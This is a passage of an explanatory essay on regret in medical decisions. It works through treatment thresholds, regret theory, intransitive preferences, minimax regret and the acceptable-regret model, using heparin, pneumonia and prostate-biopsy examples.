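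This experiment doesn't overturn the results about investors and coaches, who meant no harm. Someone who deliberately feeds a rival an allergen seems unlikely to be sorry, and participants who saw more intent expected less regret. A doctor whose patient bleeds is more like the coach. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can't use ratings of blame to measure regret, or the reverse.

Fear of blame can also affect choices without any difference in regret. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes a laboratory experiment in which people were no more willing to be selfish by doing nothing than by acting. It also describes a study by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which players let a selfish division of money go through by default more often when another person could punish them. A doctor who withholds a drug out of fear of a lawsuit may be responding to the same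 incentive, and a scale that measures only regret might miss it.

### Starting or stopping

Whether a choice counts as an omission depends on what will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose a doctor arrives in the morning and must decide whether her patient should get heparin today. If he isn't on the drug, the question is whether to treat or not. If a colleague started it overnight, the question is whether to continue or stop. Assume that his chance of a clot is the same in both cases, and so are the benefit and harm of today's treatment. The labels still change places:

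| Bad outcome | Heparin not started | Heparin already running |
|---|---|---|
| Patient without a clot bleeds | Action: she started it | Omission: she let it run |
| Patient with a clot dies without the drug | Omission: she didn't start it | Action: she stopped it |

The expected-utility threshold is the same for both columns because B and H compare having the drug with not having it. A threshold that gives extra weight to harm from actions differs between the columns. In a familiar example from Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper, many people won't end life-sustaining treatment that they would not have started for the same patient.

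People usually prefer to keep things as they are, but doing so usually requires no action. In 1992, Ritov and Baron told people that keeping the status quo required action and that doing nothing would change it, and people favoured the change. Maurice Schweitzer later found some preference for the status quo even when doing nothing wasn't an option, so a preference for inaction isn't the whole explanation.

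Feldman and Wong ran four experiments on people who had received bad news about something they had invested in and had to decide whether to commit more. People were more inclined to do so, by 0.37 standard deviations, when the description presented committing more as action and pulling back as inaction than when the labels were reversed. Here the label "action" made an option more attractive, whereas in the vaccination studies action seemed to put people off. This may be because people feel they ought to do something after a bad result, as the example of the coaches suggests.

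### The effect on the threshold

Let k be how much more strongly a doctor feels a loss that she caused by acting than an equal loss that she caused by not acting. If treating is the action, her felt regret over unnecessary treatment is k·H, and her threshold becomes:

p = kH / (B + kH)

The threshold is 50% when B and H are equal and k is 1. Doubling her felt regret of commission makes k equal to 2 and raises the threshold to 2/3, or 67%.

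A k of 2 matches the average limit among Ritov and Baron's reluctant participants, but it is higher than the students' ratings of the football coaches imply. With no earlier match, the ratings of 4.9 and 4.0 would give a k of about 1.2 and a threshold of 55%. After a defeat, the ratings of 2.9 and 4.8 would give a k of 0.6 and a threshold of 38%. These figures are rough because a scale that starts at 1 isn't designed for ratios.

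If heparin is already running, stopping is the action, so k multiplies B instead of H. The next table shows the threshold for having the drug in each case, using the worst-case figures for heparin (B = 17.5 and H = 5) in the second row:

| | Both errors felt equally | Action felt twice as strongly, drug not started | Action felt twice as strongly, drug already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = H | 50% | 67% | 33% |
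| Heparin, worst case | 22.2% | 36.4% | 12.5% |

This doctor wouldn't start heparin at a 30% chance of a clot, although expected utility favours starting it. If the patient were already on heparin, she would continue it even at a 15% chance, where expected utility favours stopping.

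## Regret theory and minimax regret

Felt regret can also grow faster than the loss itself. A doctor may feel that a mistake that takes ten years from a patient's life is far more than ten times as bad as one that takes a single year. Regret theory, which David Bell proposed in 1982 in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, allows for this. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year. Bell suggested that expected utility theory may appear to fail because it describes outcomes only by the money they bring. Someone who finds out that another choice would have paid more may feel regret, and some people will give up money to avoid that feeling.

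With two options, the theory gives an outcome c the following value, where f is what the other option would have brought:

U(c) + k·g(U(c) − U(f))

U is ordinary utility, and g converts the difference between the two outcomes into a feeling. A negative value of g is regret, and a positive one is rejoicing, the pleasure of having chosen better. The weight on these feelings is k, which is zero for someone who follows expected utility theory. (In the previous section, k applied only to harm from acting. Here it applies to both errors alike.)

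### The threshold under regret theory

Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, applied the theory to Pauker and Kassirer's problem. In the notation used so far, the four outcomes have these values:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 + k·g(B) | U2 + k·g(−H) |
| Do not treat | U3 + k·g(−B) | U4 + k·g(H) |

If the disease is present, treating brings the benefit B, adds the rejoicing g(B) and avoids the regret g(−B). Let G(x) = g(x) − g(−x), the whole emotional difference between being right and being wrong when x is at stake. The two options are equally good when:

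p·(B + k·G(B)) = (1 − p)·(H + k·G(H))

p = (H + k·G(H)) / (B + H + k·G(B) + k·G(H))

If g is linear, G(B) and G(H) are in the same ratio as B and H, so the threshold is H / (B + H), as it was for expected regret. Fujii and Osaki point out that Djulbegovic and Hozo's earlier work on regret assumed a linear function.

Their own example uses g(x) = x³, so that doubling the loss makes the regret eight times as strong. A patient with a cough and fever probably has a cold but may have pneumonia. On a scale where an untreated healthy person has utility 1 and an untreated sick one 0, treatment adds 0.45 for the sick and costs the healthy 0.2. With k = 3, the threshold is:

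(0.2 + 3 × 0.016) / (0.65 + 3 × 0.18225 + 3 × 0.016) = 19.9%

| Weight on regret (k) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8% |
| 1 | 25.5% |
| 3 | 19.9% |
| 10 | 13.7% |
| No limit | approaches 8.1% |

A patient with a 25% chance of pneumonia would stay at home under expected utility theory but see a doctor if k were above about 1.1.

Fujii and Osaki prove that when a treatment's benefit is at least as large as its harm, a larger k lowers the threshold if G(x)/x increases with x and raises it if G(x)/x decreases with x. An increasing G(x)/x means that regret and rejoicing grow faster than the amount at stake. In the example, B is 2.25 times H, but G(B) is 2.25³, or about 11.4, times G(H). A larger k puts more weight on regret, which moves the effective ratio of benefit to harm from 2.25 towards 11.4 and so lowers the threshold.

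They call the assumption that B exceeds H innocuous, but it excludes treatments whose harm is larger than their benefit, such as the stem-cell transplant for leukaemia. For that transplant, the same cubic regret would raise the threshold from 57% towards 70%. Regret that grows faster than the loss therefore raises thresholds that are already above 50% and lowers those below it.

They chose this shape because Bell showed that it can explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $1,000. For someone who values every dollar equally, B is $999 and H is $1, so the expected-utility threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the person is indifferent. Faster-growing regret lowers the threshold because missing the jackpot would hurt so much, so the person buys the ticket. A $1 policy against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000 has the same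 B and H, so the person buys that too.

It is less clear that this shape describes doctors. For heparin in the worst case, cubic regret would lower the threshold from 22.2% towards 2.3%, whereas the doctor in the previous section, for whom harm from acting felt twice as bad, had a threshold of 36.4%. Doctors' stated thresholds for tuberculosis are also far above the calculated ones. Regret that grows more slowly than the loss would raise the calculated thresholds, but probably not enough. If regret grew with the square root of the loss, a doctor who cared only about regret would have a threshold of about 14% where expected utility gives 2.5%, but most of these doctors state a threshold of at least 20%.

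Fujii and Osaki focus more on patients than on doctors, and suggest that regret may help explain why public health care costs more than governments forecast. If people's chances of illness were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecast based on expected utility would be that 69% of them seek treatment in the pneumonia example, but 80% would do so if k were 3. To keep the patients most prone to regret from taking most of the subsidised care, they propose charging more for each further visit. But they chose the cubic function and the value of 3 for illustration, and they say researchers need more evidence about which functions are realistic.

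### Preferences that run in a circle

Regret theory has a cost, which appears when there are more than two options. Take three acts, X, Y and Z, and three equally likely states of the world:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each act pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal chances, so someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, but someone with cubic regret prefers X to Y. Y pays 1 more than X in states 1 and 2, and X pays 2 more than Y in state 3. The differences in utility cancel out, but a difference of 2 produces eight times as much regret as a difference of 1, so X's advantage in state 3 outweighs Y's advantages in states 1 and 2. In the same way, this person prefers Y to Z because of state 2, and Z to X because of state 1.

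These preferences are intransitive because X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. The standard objection is that a trader could exploit them as a "money pump". A person who holds Y will pay a small fee to swap it for X, another to swap X for Z, and a third to swap Z for Y. That person has then paid three fees to end up with the original act, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Loomes and Sugden replied in 1987, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, by extending the theory to choices among more than two acts. Under their extension, people whose pairwise preferences run in a circle eventually stop trading, so nobody can pump them into bankruptcy. In the example, each of the three acts is the best in one state, the second best in another and the worst in the third. When all three are on offer, any rule that treats the states and acts alike must rank them equally, so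 there is no reason to pay for a swap. Only people who consider each offer as if the third act did not exist can be pumped. I find this a good answer to the threat of bankruptcy, but it means that whether someone prefers X to Y depends on whether Z is available.

A treatment threshold avoids the problem because it compares only two options, and a cycle of preferences needs at least three. As the probability of disease rises, treating becomes steadily more attractive relative to not treating, so the two are equal at exactly one probability. Fujii and Osaki therefore call the restriction to two options essential, and recommend modified, transitive versions of regret theory for choices among more than two.

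Adding one option to their pneumonia example is enough to bring the circle back. Suppose there is also a half dose, with half the benefit and half the harm. Under expected utility theory the threshold is 30.8% for every pair of options. With cubic regret and k = 3, the thresholds are:

| Comparison | Threshold for choosing the larger dose |
|---|---|
| Full dose or nothing | 19.9% |
| Half dose or nothing | 26.5% |
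| Full dose or half dose | 26.5% |

The patient with a 25% chance of pneumonia prefers the full dose to nothing, nothing to the half dose, and the half dose to the full dose. This cycle arises because large differences between outcomes count more than proportionally, so the full benefit can be worth pursuing even when neither half is worth pursuing alone. A similar cycle could arise when a doctor can treat, withhold treatment or order a test.

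### Do people choose in circles?

Experiments with gambles have found such circular preferences. Their starting point was preference reversal, in which people choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. This looks intransitive, but it could also arise because people approach pricing and choosing differently, or from the way experimenters elicit prices or the lottery that determines which answer earns real money. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) reports an experiment designed so that none of these could produce a systematic pattern. Participants still violated transitivity systematically, in a way consistent with regret theory.

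Regret theory predicts that choices depend on which outcomes fall in the same state of the world, because people compare those outcomes. Earlier experiments seemed to show this, but they often changed the number of states as well. Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested the two influences separately and found that the apparent effect of regret was largely due to "event-splitting", a tendency to give an outcome more weight when it appears in more states, even if its total probability is the same. Humphrey confirmed this in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995), both for people with complete information and for people without it.

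Event-splitting can have a large effect on choices. Suppose one bet pays 20 with a 40% chance and another pays 15 with a 60% chance. Showing the 60% as two columns of 30%, each paying 15, changes neither bet. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, tested such splits on 400 people online with real payments. Splitting the state that favoured the safer bet raised the share choosing it by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added 6 or 7 points, and moving part of the split state to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9 points.

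The circles can't all be due to event-splitting. Humphrey's later paper, *Non-Transitive Choice*, reports that they reappeared in experiments that controlled for it, and describes another experiment whose circles event-splitting could not explain. But the circles also depended on how the experimenters presented the problem. This doesn't rule out regret theory, because a table that lines up outcomes state by state may prompt people to make the comparisons that regret requires. It suggests, though, that someone who compares treatments in a table might choose differently from someone who hears each one described separately.

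### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rule that uses regret without any probabilities. For each action, one finds the largest regret it could lead to, and then chooses the action for which this is smallest. The largest regret from treating is H, and the largest from not treating is B. The doctor should therefore treat if B exceeds H, whatever the probability of disease. (In the dual-processing model, someone who decides by intuition alone follows a similar rule.)

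In the worst case for heparin, B is 17.5 points and H is 5, so she should give it to every patient who might have a clot, even if the chance is one in a million. For the leukaemia transplant, H is larger than B, so she should not recommend it to anyone who might avoid a relapse without it. Expected utility would favour the same choices if every probability were 50%.

Minimax regret is also an extreme form of regret theory. If regret grows with the nth power of the loss and a doctor cares only about regret, her threshold is Hⁿ / (Bⁿ + Hⁿ). For heparin, the threshold is 22.2% when n is 1, 2.3% when n is 3 and 0.2% when n is 5. As n rises, the largest regret outweighs the others and the threshold approaches zero.

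Minimax regret differs from maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst outcome. Suppose a treatment raises a sick patient's utility from 0 to 0.05 and lowers a healthy one's from 1 to 0.8. Maximin leads to treatment, because the worst outcome is then 0.05 rather than 0. Minimax regret leads to no treatment, because treating a healthy patient loses 0.2, while leaving a sick one untreated loses only 0.05. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in the class of problems it studies, maximin keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show.

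*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) illustrates the difference between maximin and minimax regret with a disaster that is terrible under every plan. Maximin chooses the plan that is least bad in the disaster, even if the plans barely differ there and differ greatly elsewhere. Minimax regret ignores the part of a loss that no plan could have avoided. In a simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under maximin, which here means minimising the worst cost.

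### Treating by lottery

A doctor can reduce her largest regret further by leaving the choice to chance. If she treats with probability z, her expected regret is (1 − z)·B when the patient has the disease and z·H when he doesn't. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

z = B / (B + H)

For heparin, z is 77.8%, and her expected regret is 3.9 points whether or not the patient has a clot. Without the lottery, the lowest maximum regret she could achieve was 5 points. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for minimax regret, which is BH / (B + H) with randomisation and the smaller of B and H without it.

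The tent graph peaks at 3.9 points, where treating, not treating and any lottery between them have the same expected regret. No rule that ignores the probability can therefore guarantee an expected regret below 3.9 points.

A health service could apply the lottery to a group of similar patients by giving the drug to 78% of them, chosen at random. The economist Charles Manski compares this to an investor who spreads money over several assets. Dividing the patients means that some will get the worse option, but it avoids the risk of giving that option to everyone. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may forbid this. The service must then choose the option that would have gone to at least half of the patients, which again means giving the drug if B exceeds H.

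### Options that nobody chooses

Minimax regret can produce the same preference cycles as regret theory. In the earlier example, the largest possible regret is 1 from choosing X over Y and 2 from choosing Y over X, so the rule selects X. Applied to the other two pairs, it selects Y over Z and Z over X.

The rule has a different problem when all the options are available at once. An option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is best. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three possible projects, here called P, Q and R. The table shows the cost of each in three scenarios, with profits as negative numbers. The planner may build any combination, and the costs add up.

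| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| R | 0 | 3 | −2 |

The planner should build P and Q if R isn't available, but only Q if it is. Without R, the largest regret for P and Q is 1. When R is available, building Q and R together would earn 4 in scenario C, where P and Q earn only 1, so the largest regret for P and Q rises to 3, while for Q alone it is 2. Whether R is available therefore affects whether the planner should build P, even though the planner doesn't build R in either case.

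Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds the right alternative. A company could exploit this by proposing a project that it doesn't expect to build. This matters in practice because National Grid has used the rule in Britain, under the name "least worst regret", to decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce.

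A different regret-based rule cannot easily avoid the problem either. Anderson and Zachary also prove that if such a rule is continuous, never favours higher regret and is immune to irrelevant alternatives, it must be equivalent to minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities. Expected regret is immune because, as Halpern noted, a new option raises the expected regret of all the old ones equally. A planner who wants to use regret without probabilities has to accept that the choice between two options can depend on which others are listed.

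### Choosing without probabilities

The main argument for minimax regret is that planners sometimes have no credible probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give the example of British homes that may switch from gas to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps. The outcome depends on government policy, technology and public attitudes, and they see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to it. A fixed rule also protects a public body from the suspicion that it chose its probabilities to favour one company.

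*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) makes a similar case for decisions that depend on competing scientific theories. For example, several dozen groups run climate models, and past data don't show which model is best. Manski and two colleagues proposed treating each credible model as possibly true and choosing the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret across them, instead of averaging their forecasts. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) argues that a policy with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal", meaning that it can't be much worse than the best policy, whichever theory is true.

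Manski applies minimax regret to treatments whose effects are known only within limits. Suppose that between 40% and 60% of patients survive with an old treatment, and between 20% and 90% with a new one. Maximin favors the old treatment because its worst-case survival rate is higher (40% versus 20%). Minimax regret favors the new one, because keeping the old treatment could lower survival by up to 50 points (90 − 40), and switching could lower it by up to 40 (60 − 20). If a health service can divide its patients between the two, minimax regret assigns 50/90 of them, or about 56%, to the new treatment, which limits the largest regret to about 22 points.

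The argument is much weaker for a doctor who suspects a clot, because she knows roughly how common clots are. If her patient has a 5% chance of one, the worst-case figures give treatment an expected regret of 4.75 points, compared with 0.9 for withholding the drug. Under minimax regret, she would still treat him. As Anderson and Zachary point out, a few scenarios often determine the rule's whole answer, so a planner who avoids choosing probabilities may be choosing scenarios just as arbitrarily.

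They also describe a compromise for someone who can't give one probability but can rule some out. That person chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected regret over the remaining probabilities. This is the expected-utility choice if only one probability remains, and the minimax-regret choice if none can be ruled out. Suppose the doctor knows only that the chance of a clot is between 5% and 10%. Her expected regret could be as high as 4.75 points if she treats and 1.75 if she doesn't, so she should withhold heparin. If the chance could be as high as 40%, her expected regret from not treating could reach 7 points, so she should give it.

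## Acceptable regret

In *Acceptable regret in medical decision making* (1999), Djulbegovic, Hozo and two colleagues proposed a rule in which a doctor sets a limit, R0, on the expected regret she is willing to tolerate. Either of two actions is acceptable if its expected regret is within that limit, even if the other has less. Scarffe and colleagues quote the paper's definition of acceptable regret as the level "which the decision maker can comfortably tolerate". The paper suggested that the idea might be useful as advice to doctors as well as a description of how they behave.

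### The two cut-offs

Withholding treatment has an expected regret of p·B, so it is tolerable when:

p·B ≤ R0, or p ≤ R0 / B

Treating has an expected regret of (1 − p)·H, so it is tolerable when:

(1 − p)·H ≤ R0, or p ≥ 1 − R0 / H

R0 has the same units as B and H. In the worst case for heparin, where B is 17.5 percentage points and H is 5, a doctor whose R0 is 1 point can tolerate withholding the drug if the chance of a clot is at most 5.7% and giving it if the chance is at least 80%.

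The first cut-off doesn't depend on the drug's harm because a doctor who withholds the drug can only err by missing a clot. The second doesn't depend on the drug's benefit because a doctor who gives it can only err by treating someone who didn't need it.

Ignoring harm can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a new drug has the same benefit as heparin but a harm of only 0.1 points. The expected-utility threshold falls from 22.2% to 0.6%, but the doctor can still tolerate withholding the drug when the chance of a clot is as high as 5.7%. If she withholds it from 1,000 patients who each have a 5% chance of a clot, she fails to prevent about 9 deaths and avoids one dangerous bleed.

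Malaria is a real example of a disease with a low threshold. Van den Ende and Koole (2011), in the archived comments on Tsalatsanis and colleagues' 2010 paper, note that doctors in developing countries treat it at the slightest suspicion, because it is often deadly and the drugs are cheap and have almost no side effects. A doctor who asked only whether she could live with not treating would miss half of that argument. (They were correcting the 2010 paper's threshold for a harmless treatment, and Tsalatsanis accepted the correction.)

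### When neither action is tolerable, or both are

The table shows how the cut-offs for heparin change with the limit:

| Limit (R0), in points | Withholding is tolerable up to | Treating is tolerable from | Between the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 95% | Neither |
| 1 | 5.7% | 80% | Neither |
| 2 | 11.4% | 60% | Neither |
| 3.9 | 22.2% | 22.2% | No gap |
| 4.5 | 25.7% | 10% | Both |
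| 5 | 28.6% | 0% | Both |

There is a range where neither action is tolerable if the first cut-off is below the second:

R0 / B < 1 − R0 / H

R0 < BH / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the height of the tent graph's peak, which is 3.9 points for heparin. If R0 is above the peak, the ranges overlap, so both actions are tolerable at some probabilities.

A limit below the peak never permits the worse action, because withholding is then tolerable only below the expected-utility threshold and treating only above it. However, many patients fall in the gap, where neither action is tolerable. With a limit above the peak, the doctor always has a tolerable action, but it may be the worse one. If her limit is 4.5 points and the chance of a clot is 25%, the expected regret is 4.4 points for withholding heparin and 3.75 for giving it. She can tolerate either, although giving it is better.

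She can never lose more than R0 in expected utility this way, because the better action's expected regret can't be less than zero. But small losses add up across patients, and a doctor who tolerates 1 point of expected regret per patient may tolerate 10 avoidable deaths among 1,000 patients. The limit also applies only to the average. If she withholds heparin from a patient with a 5% chance of a clot and the patient turns out to have one, her regret is the full 17.5 points.

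Acceptable regret could explain why some experts wanted to be more than 95% certain of a clot before giving anticoagulants, since a regret limit of 0.25 points produces that cut-off. However, the same limit allows a doctor to withhold the drug only if the chance of a clot is below 1.4%. The explanation therefore works only if doctors apply the limit to treating but not to withholding, perhaps because they think doing nothing needs no defence.

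### Good enough rather than best

This way of choosing resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means setting a standard, examining options one at a time and taking the first that meets it. R0 can serve as that standard. *When Is Diagnostic Testing Inappropriate or Irrational?* (Hozo and Djulbegovic, 2008) places its model among theories of bounded rationality, which concern how people decide with limited time, information and ability to calculate.

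Satisficing better explains why terms are missing from the cut-offs. A doctor considering sending a patient home needs to estimate only the chance of disease and the benefit of treatment. If the expected regret is small enough, she can stop without estimating the harm of treatment. This saves effort when data on harm are poor, but it could also lead her to overlook a nearly harmless drug.

The order in which a doctor considers the options can also determine what she does. If R0 is 4.5 points and the chance of a clot is 15%, withholding heparin has an expected regret of 2.6 points and giving it has 4.25, so both are below her limit. She sends the patient home if she thinks of that first, while a colleague with the same limit and estimates prescribes heparin if he thinks of that first. Expected utility theory could explain this only by a difference in their probabilities or values.

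Simon also described how people search for new options when none meets their standard, and lower the standard if the search fails. A doctor in the gap between the cut-offs can likewise order a test or accept more regret.

### Asking doctors what they can tolerate

Few doctors could say how many points of mortality they would tolerate. Tsalatsanis and colleagues therefore expressed R0 in 2010 as a share of the benefit or the harm. If a doctor is willing to lose a share rb of the benefit when she wrongly withholds treatment, R0 is rb·B. If she is willing to cause a share rh of the harm when she wrongly treats, R0 is rh·H. Substituting these into the two cut-offs gives:

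- withholding is tolerable when p ≤ rb
- treating is tolerable when p ≥ 1 − rh

B and H both cancel out. A doctor whose rb is 5% can withhold treatment at a 5% chance of disease, whether the disease is a cold or a lung clot. With a fixed limit of 1 point, she can withhold heparin up to a 5.7% chance of a clot, but can withhold a treatment that gains only 2 points up to a 50% chance of the illness. The fixed limit seems more sensible, though it depends on how she divides up her decisions. If she considered two half doses of heparin separately, each with half the benefit, she could withhold both up to an 11.4% chance of a clot.

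To find these shares, Tsalatsanis and colleagues ask the doctor to imagine 100 patients with the same probability of disease as her own patient. In their biopsy example, the two hypothetical doctors' patient has a 20% chance of prostate cancer, so 20 of 100 such men would have cancer. The first doctor, who favours a biopsy, says she could tolerate missing 1 of the 20 cancers, so her rb is 1/20, or 5%. The second, who opposes it, could tolerate 40 unnecessary biopsies among the 80 men without cancer, so rh is 50%. According to the paper, the first doctor would therefore tolerate skipping a biopsy when the chance of cancer is below 5%, and the second would tolerate performing one when it is above 50%.

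These cut-offs don't match the doctors' answers. The first doctor said she could tolerate one missed cancer per 100 men, but skipping the biopsy for 100 men who each have a 5% chance of cancer would miss five. The cut-off that fits her answer is 1%. The second doctor could tolerate 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men, but performing biopsies on 100 men who each have a 50% chance would cause 50. His cut-off should be 60%. The error comes from dividing by only the men with cancer, or only those without it, when expected regret is an average over all 100.

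Each doctor also answers a question about the mistake that the recommended action would avoid. The first doctor rated her regret at 50 for a missed biopsy and 10 for an unnecessary one, so her limit is 5% of 50, or 2.5. For her patient, the expected regret is 0.8 × 10, or 8, with a biopsy and 0.2 × 50, or 10, without one. Both exceed her limit, but the procedure recommends the biopsy without checking it against that limit.

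The 2010 paper also uses R0 as a tolerance for the difference in regret between two strategies. At a threshold of 20%, the prediction model for biopsies had the lowest expected regret, but biopsying nobody was within the limit of 0.01. Tsalatsanis and colleagues call the two "equivalent in regret" and recommend biopsying nobody, since the model is then unnecessary. On their scale, 0.01 is equivalent to one missed cancer per 100 men. It could be reasonable to accept that difference to avoid the work of using the model, but one could also include the work in the model's expected utility and compare the strategies as usual.

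### A cancer trial that stopped early

*When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* (Djulbegovic and Hozo, 2007) applies acceptable regret to medical research. The action is to accept a positive finding, and p is the probability that the finding is true. Wrongly accepting it causes the harm H, and wrongly rejecting it loses the benefit B.

Djulbegovic and Hozo use the example of a trial that compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy for oesophageal cancer. The investigators planned to enrol 150 patients but stopped after 121, because 88% of the patients on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59% of those on the combination. The combined treatment killed 2% of patients, which leaves a net benefit of 27 percentage points and a harm of 2, a ratio of 13.5. Djulbegovic and Hozo also consider a worst case in which the treatment kills 12%.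 The net benefit is then 17 points and the harm 12, a ratio of 1.4.

They put the probability that the combination is better at 95% in the best case and 80% in the worst. Both exceed their respective expected-utility thresholds of 7% and 41%, which favours accepting the result. But in the worst case, the 95% confidence interval is 61% to 99% for the probability and 11% to 72% for the threshold. Because these intervals overlap, Djulbegovic and Hozo thought the investigators might have stopped too early, and used acceptable regret as a further check.

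They set R0 at a share r of the benefit. Accepting the finding is then tolerable when:

(1 − p)·H ≤ r·B

p ≥ 1 − r·B/H

This formula reproduces their thresholds of 86%, 58% and 6% for the worst case, when r is 10%, 30% and 67%. For the best case it gives negative numbers, which they report as a threshold of zero. The table adds what the thresholds would be if R0 were a share of the harm instead:

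| Share tolerated | Worst case, share of benefit | Worst case, share of harm | Best case, share of benefit | Best case, share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 67% | 6% | 33% | 0% | 33% |

In the best case, a doctor who tolerates a 10% loss would accept the treatment with no evidence for it if the loss is a share of the benefit, but would want 90% certainty if it is a share of the harm. Djulbegovic and Hozo acknowledge that one could tie R0 to harms, but they chose benefits because trials set out to measure them, while data on harms are often limited. However, the formula includes H either way, so poor data on harms affect both versions. Their choice also describes a loss that doesn't occur, since patients given an ineffective treatment suffer its harm but have no benefit to lose.

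They warn that r has a maximum for anyone who wants to respect expected utility theory. To find it, one can require that accepting a finding never becomes tolerable below the expected-utility threshold:

1 − r·B/H ≥ H / (B + H)

r ≤ H / (B + H)

The largest permissible share therefore equals the expected-utility threshold, which is 41% in the worst case and 7% in the best. At that share, R0 is BH / (B + H), which is again the peak of the tent graph. The 67% tolerance exceeds this share in the worst case, and all three tolerances exceed it in the best.

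Djulbegovic and Hozo conclude that the investigators seem to have been right to stop, because the 80% probability is above the threshold for any tolerance greater than 10%, although their formula requires a tolerance of at least 14%. This adds little reassurance. At a 30% tolerance, the confidence intervals still overlap slightly. The intervals separate at 67%, but a doctor with that tolerance would accept a treatment with only a 10% chance of being better, while expected utility requires 41%.

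The 67% figure also seems to rest on a misreading. The investigators designed the trial to detect an improvement in two-year survival "from 10%–30%". Djulbegovic and Hozo take this to mean a gain of between 10 and 30 points, and infer that the investigators would have been content with a third of the largest gain. The phrase more likely means a rise from 10% to 30%. Detecting that rise takes about 160 patients by the standard formula, close to the planned 150, while detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take more than 500. If the investigators hoped for 20 points and got 29, they could have lost about 31% of the gain and still reached their goal. That would put the worst-case threshold at 57%.

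Even a small tolerance can make the rule much stricter than expected utility. Djulbegovic and Hozo consider meta-analyses that combine small, inconclusive studies, whose findings have a 41% chance of being true. Expected utility theory accepts these findings if the benefit is more than 1.44 times the harm. With a tolerance of 1% of the benefit, the benefit must be at least 59 times the harm, because the harm multiplied by its 59% probability can't exceed 1% of the benefit. If the tolerance, r, is zero, only a finding that is certain to be true is acceptable.

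### Ordering a test

A doctor who can tolerate neither treating nor withholding may order a test and follow its result. For a test with sensitivity S and specificity Sp, her expected regret is:

p × (1 − S)·B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)·H

This is a weighted average of (1 − S)·B and (1 − Sp)·H, so it always lies between them. For the earlier test for clots, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, they are 1.75 points and 1 point. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2006), in *Explaining Variation in Practice*, conclude that a doctor can never tolerate the test if R0 is below both numbers, and always can if it is above both. (Any risk from the test itself raises both.)

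A doctor with a limit of 1.75 points can therefore tolerate testing every patient. For a patient with a 1% chance of a clot, testing has an expected regret of about 1 point, compared with less than 0.2 for sending them home. The test improves decisions only if the chance of a clot is between about 6% and 70%, so this doctor may order many tests that do more harm than good.

Djulbegovic and Hozo suggest that doctors overtest because (1 − S)·B is larger than (1 − Sp)·H in most clinical situations. This difference matters if R0 lies between the two numbers, but it doesn't by itself put R0 above both. With a limit of 1.5 points, the test for clots is tolerable at any probability up to 67%, including the very low ones where doctors are most likely to overtest.

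Hozo and Djulbegovic developed this model further in a 2008 paper. They report that doctors who take acceptable regret into account tend to order tests at higher probabilities of disease than expected utility theory predicts. In the clot test example, a doctor with a limit of 1.75 points can tolerate doing nothing up to a 10% chance of a clot, although testing is already worthwhile at 6%. They also explain why doctors overtest when their regret over wrong decisions is extremely small, and conclude that doctors don't act irrationally when they order tests in usual practice.

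But the same limit can justify testing too little and testing too much. At an 8% chance of disease, a doctor who first considers sending the patient home may skip a useful test, and at a 1% chance, one who first considers testing may order a useless one. Doctors may also have different limits for withholding, testing and treating. Some set of limits therefore fits almost any choice, so differences between doctors aren't evidence for the model. A fair test requires measuring R0 separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. *Acceptable regret model in the end-of-life setting* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic, 2017) took a step towards this by interviewing 48 terminally ill patients.

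Anyone applying the 2008 equations should use the clarification and corrections that Hozo and Djulbegovic published in 2009. DeKay (2009) commented on the equations in *Physicians' Anticipated Regret and Diagnostic Testing*, and Hozo and Djulbegovic (2009) replied by asking whether holding doctors to expected utility theory would make them order more tests. The results for the clot test follow directly from the definition of expected regret, so they don't depend on these equations.

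### Maximising utility within a limit

Djulbegovic and Hozo suggested in 2007 that it is arguably most rational to choose the option with the highest expected utility while keeping regret below the acceptable level. This rule would prevent a doctor from using acceptable regret to justify the worse of two tolerable actions.

With expected regret, however, the limit can never change which of two actions is better. The better action always has the lower expected regret, so if its regret exceeds the limit, the other's does too. The doctor can use the limit only to decide whether she should look for a third option.

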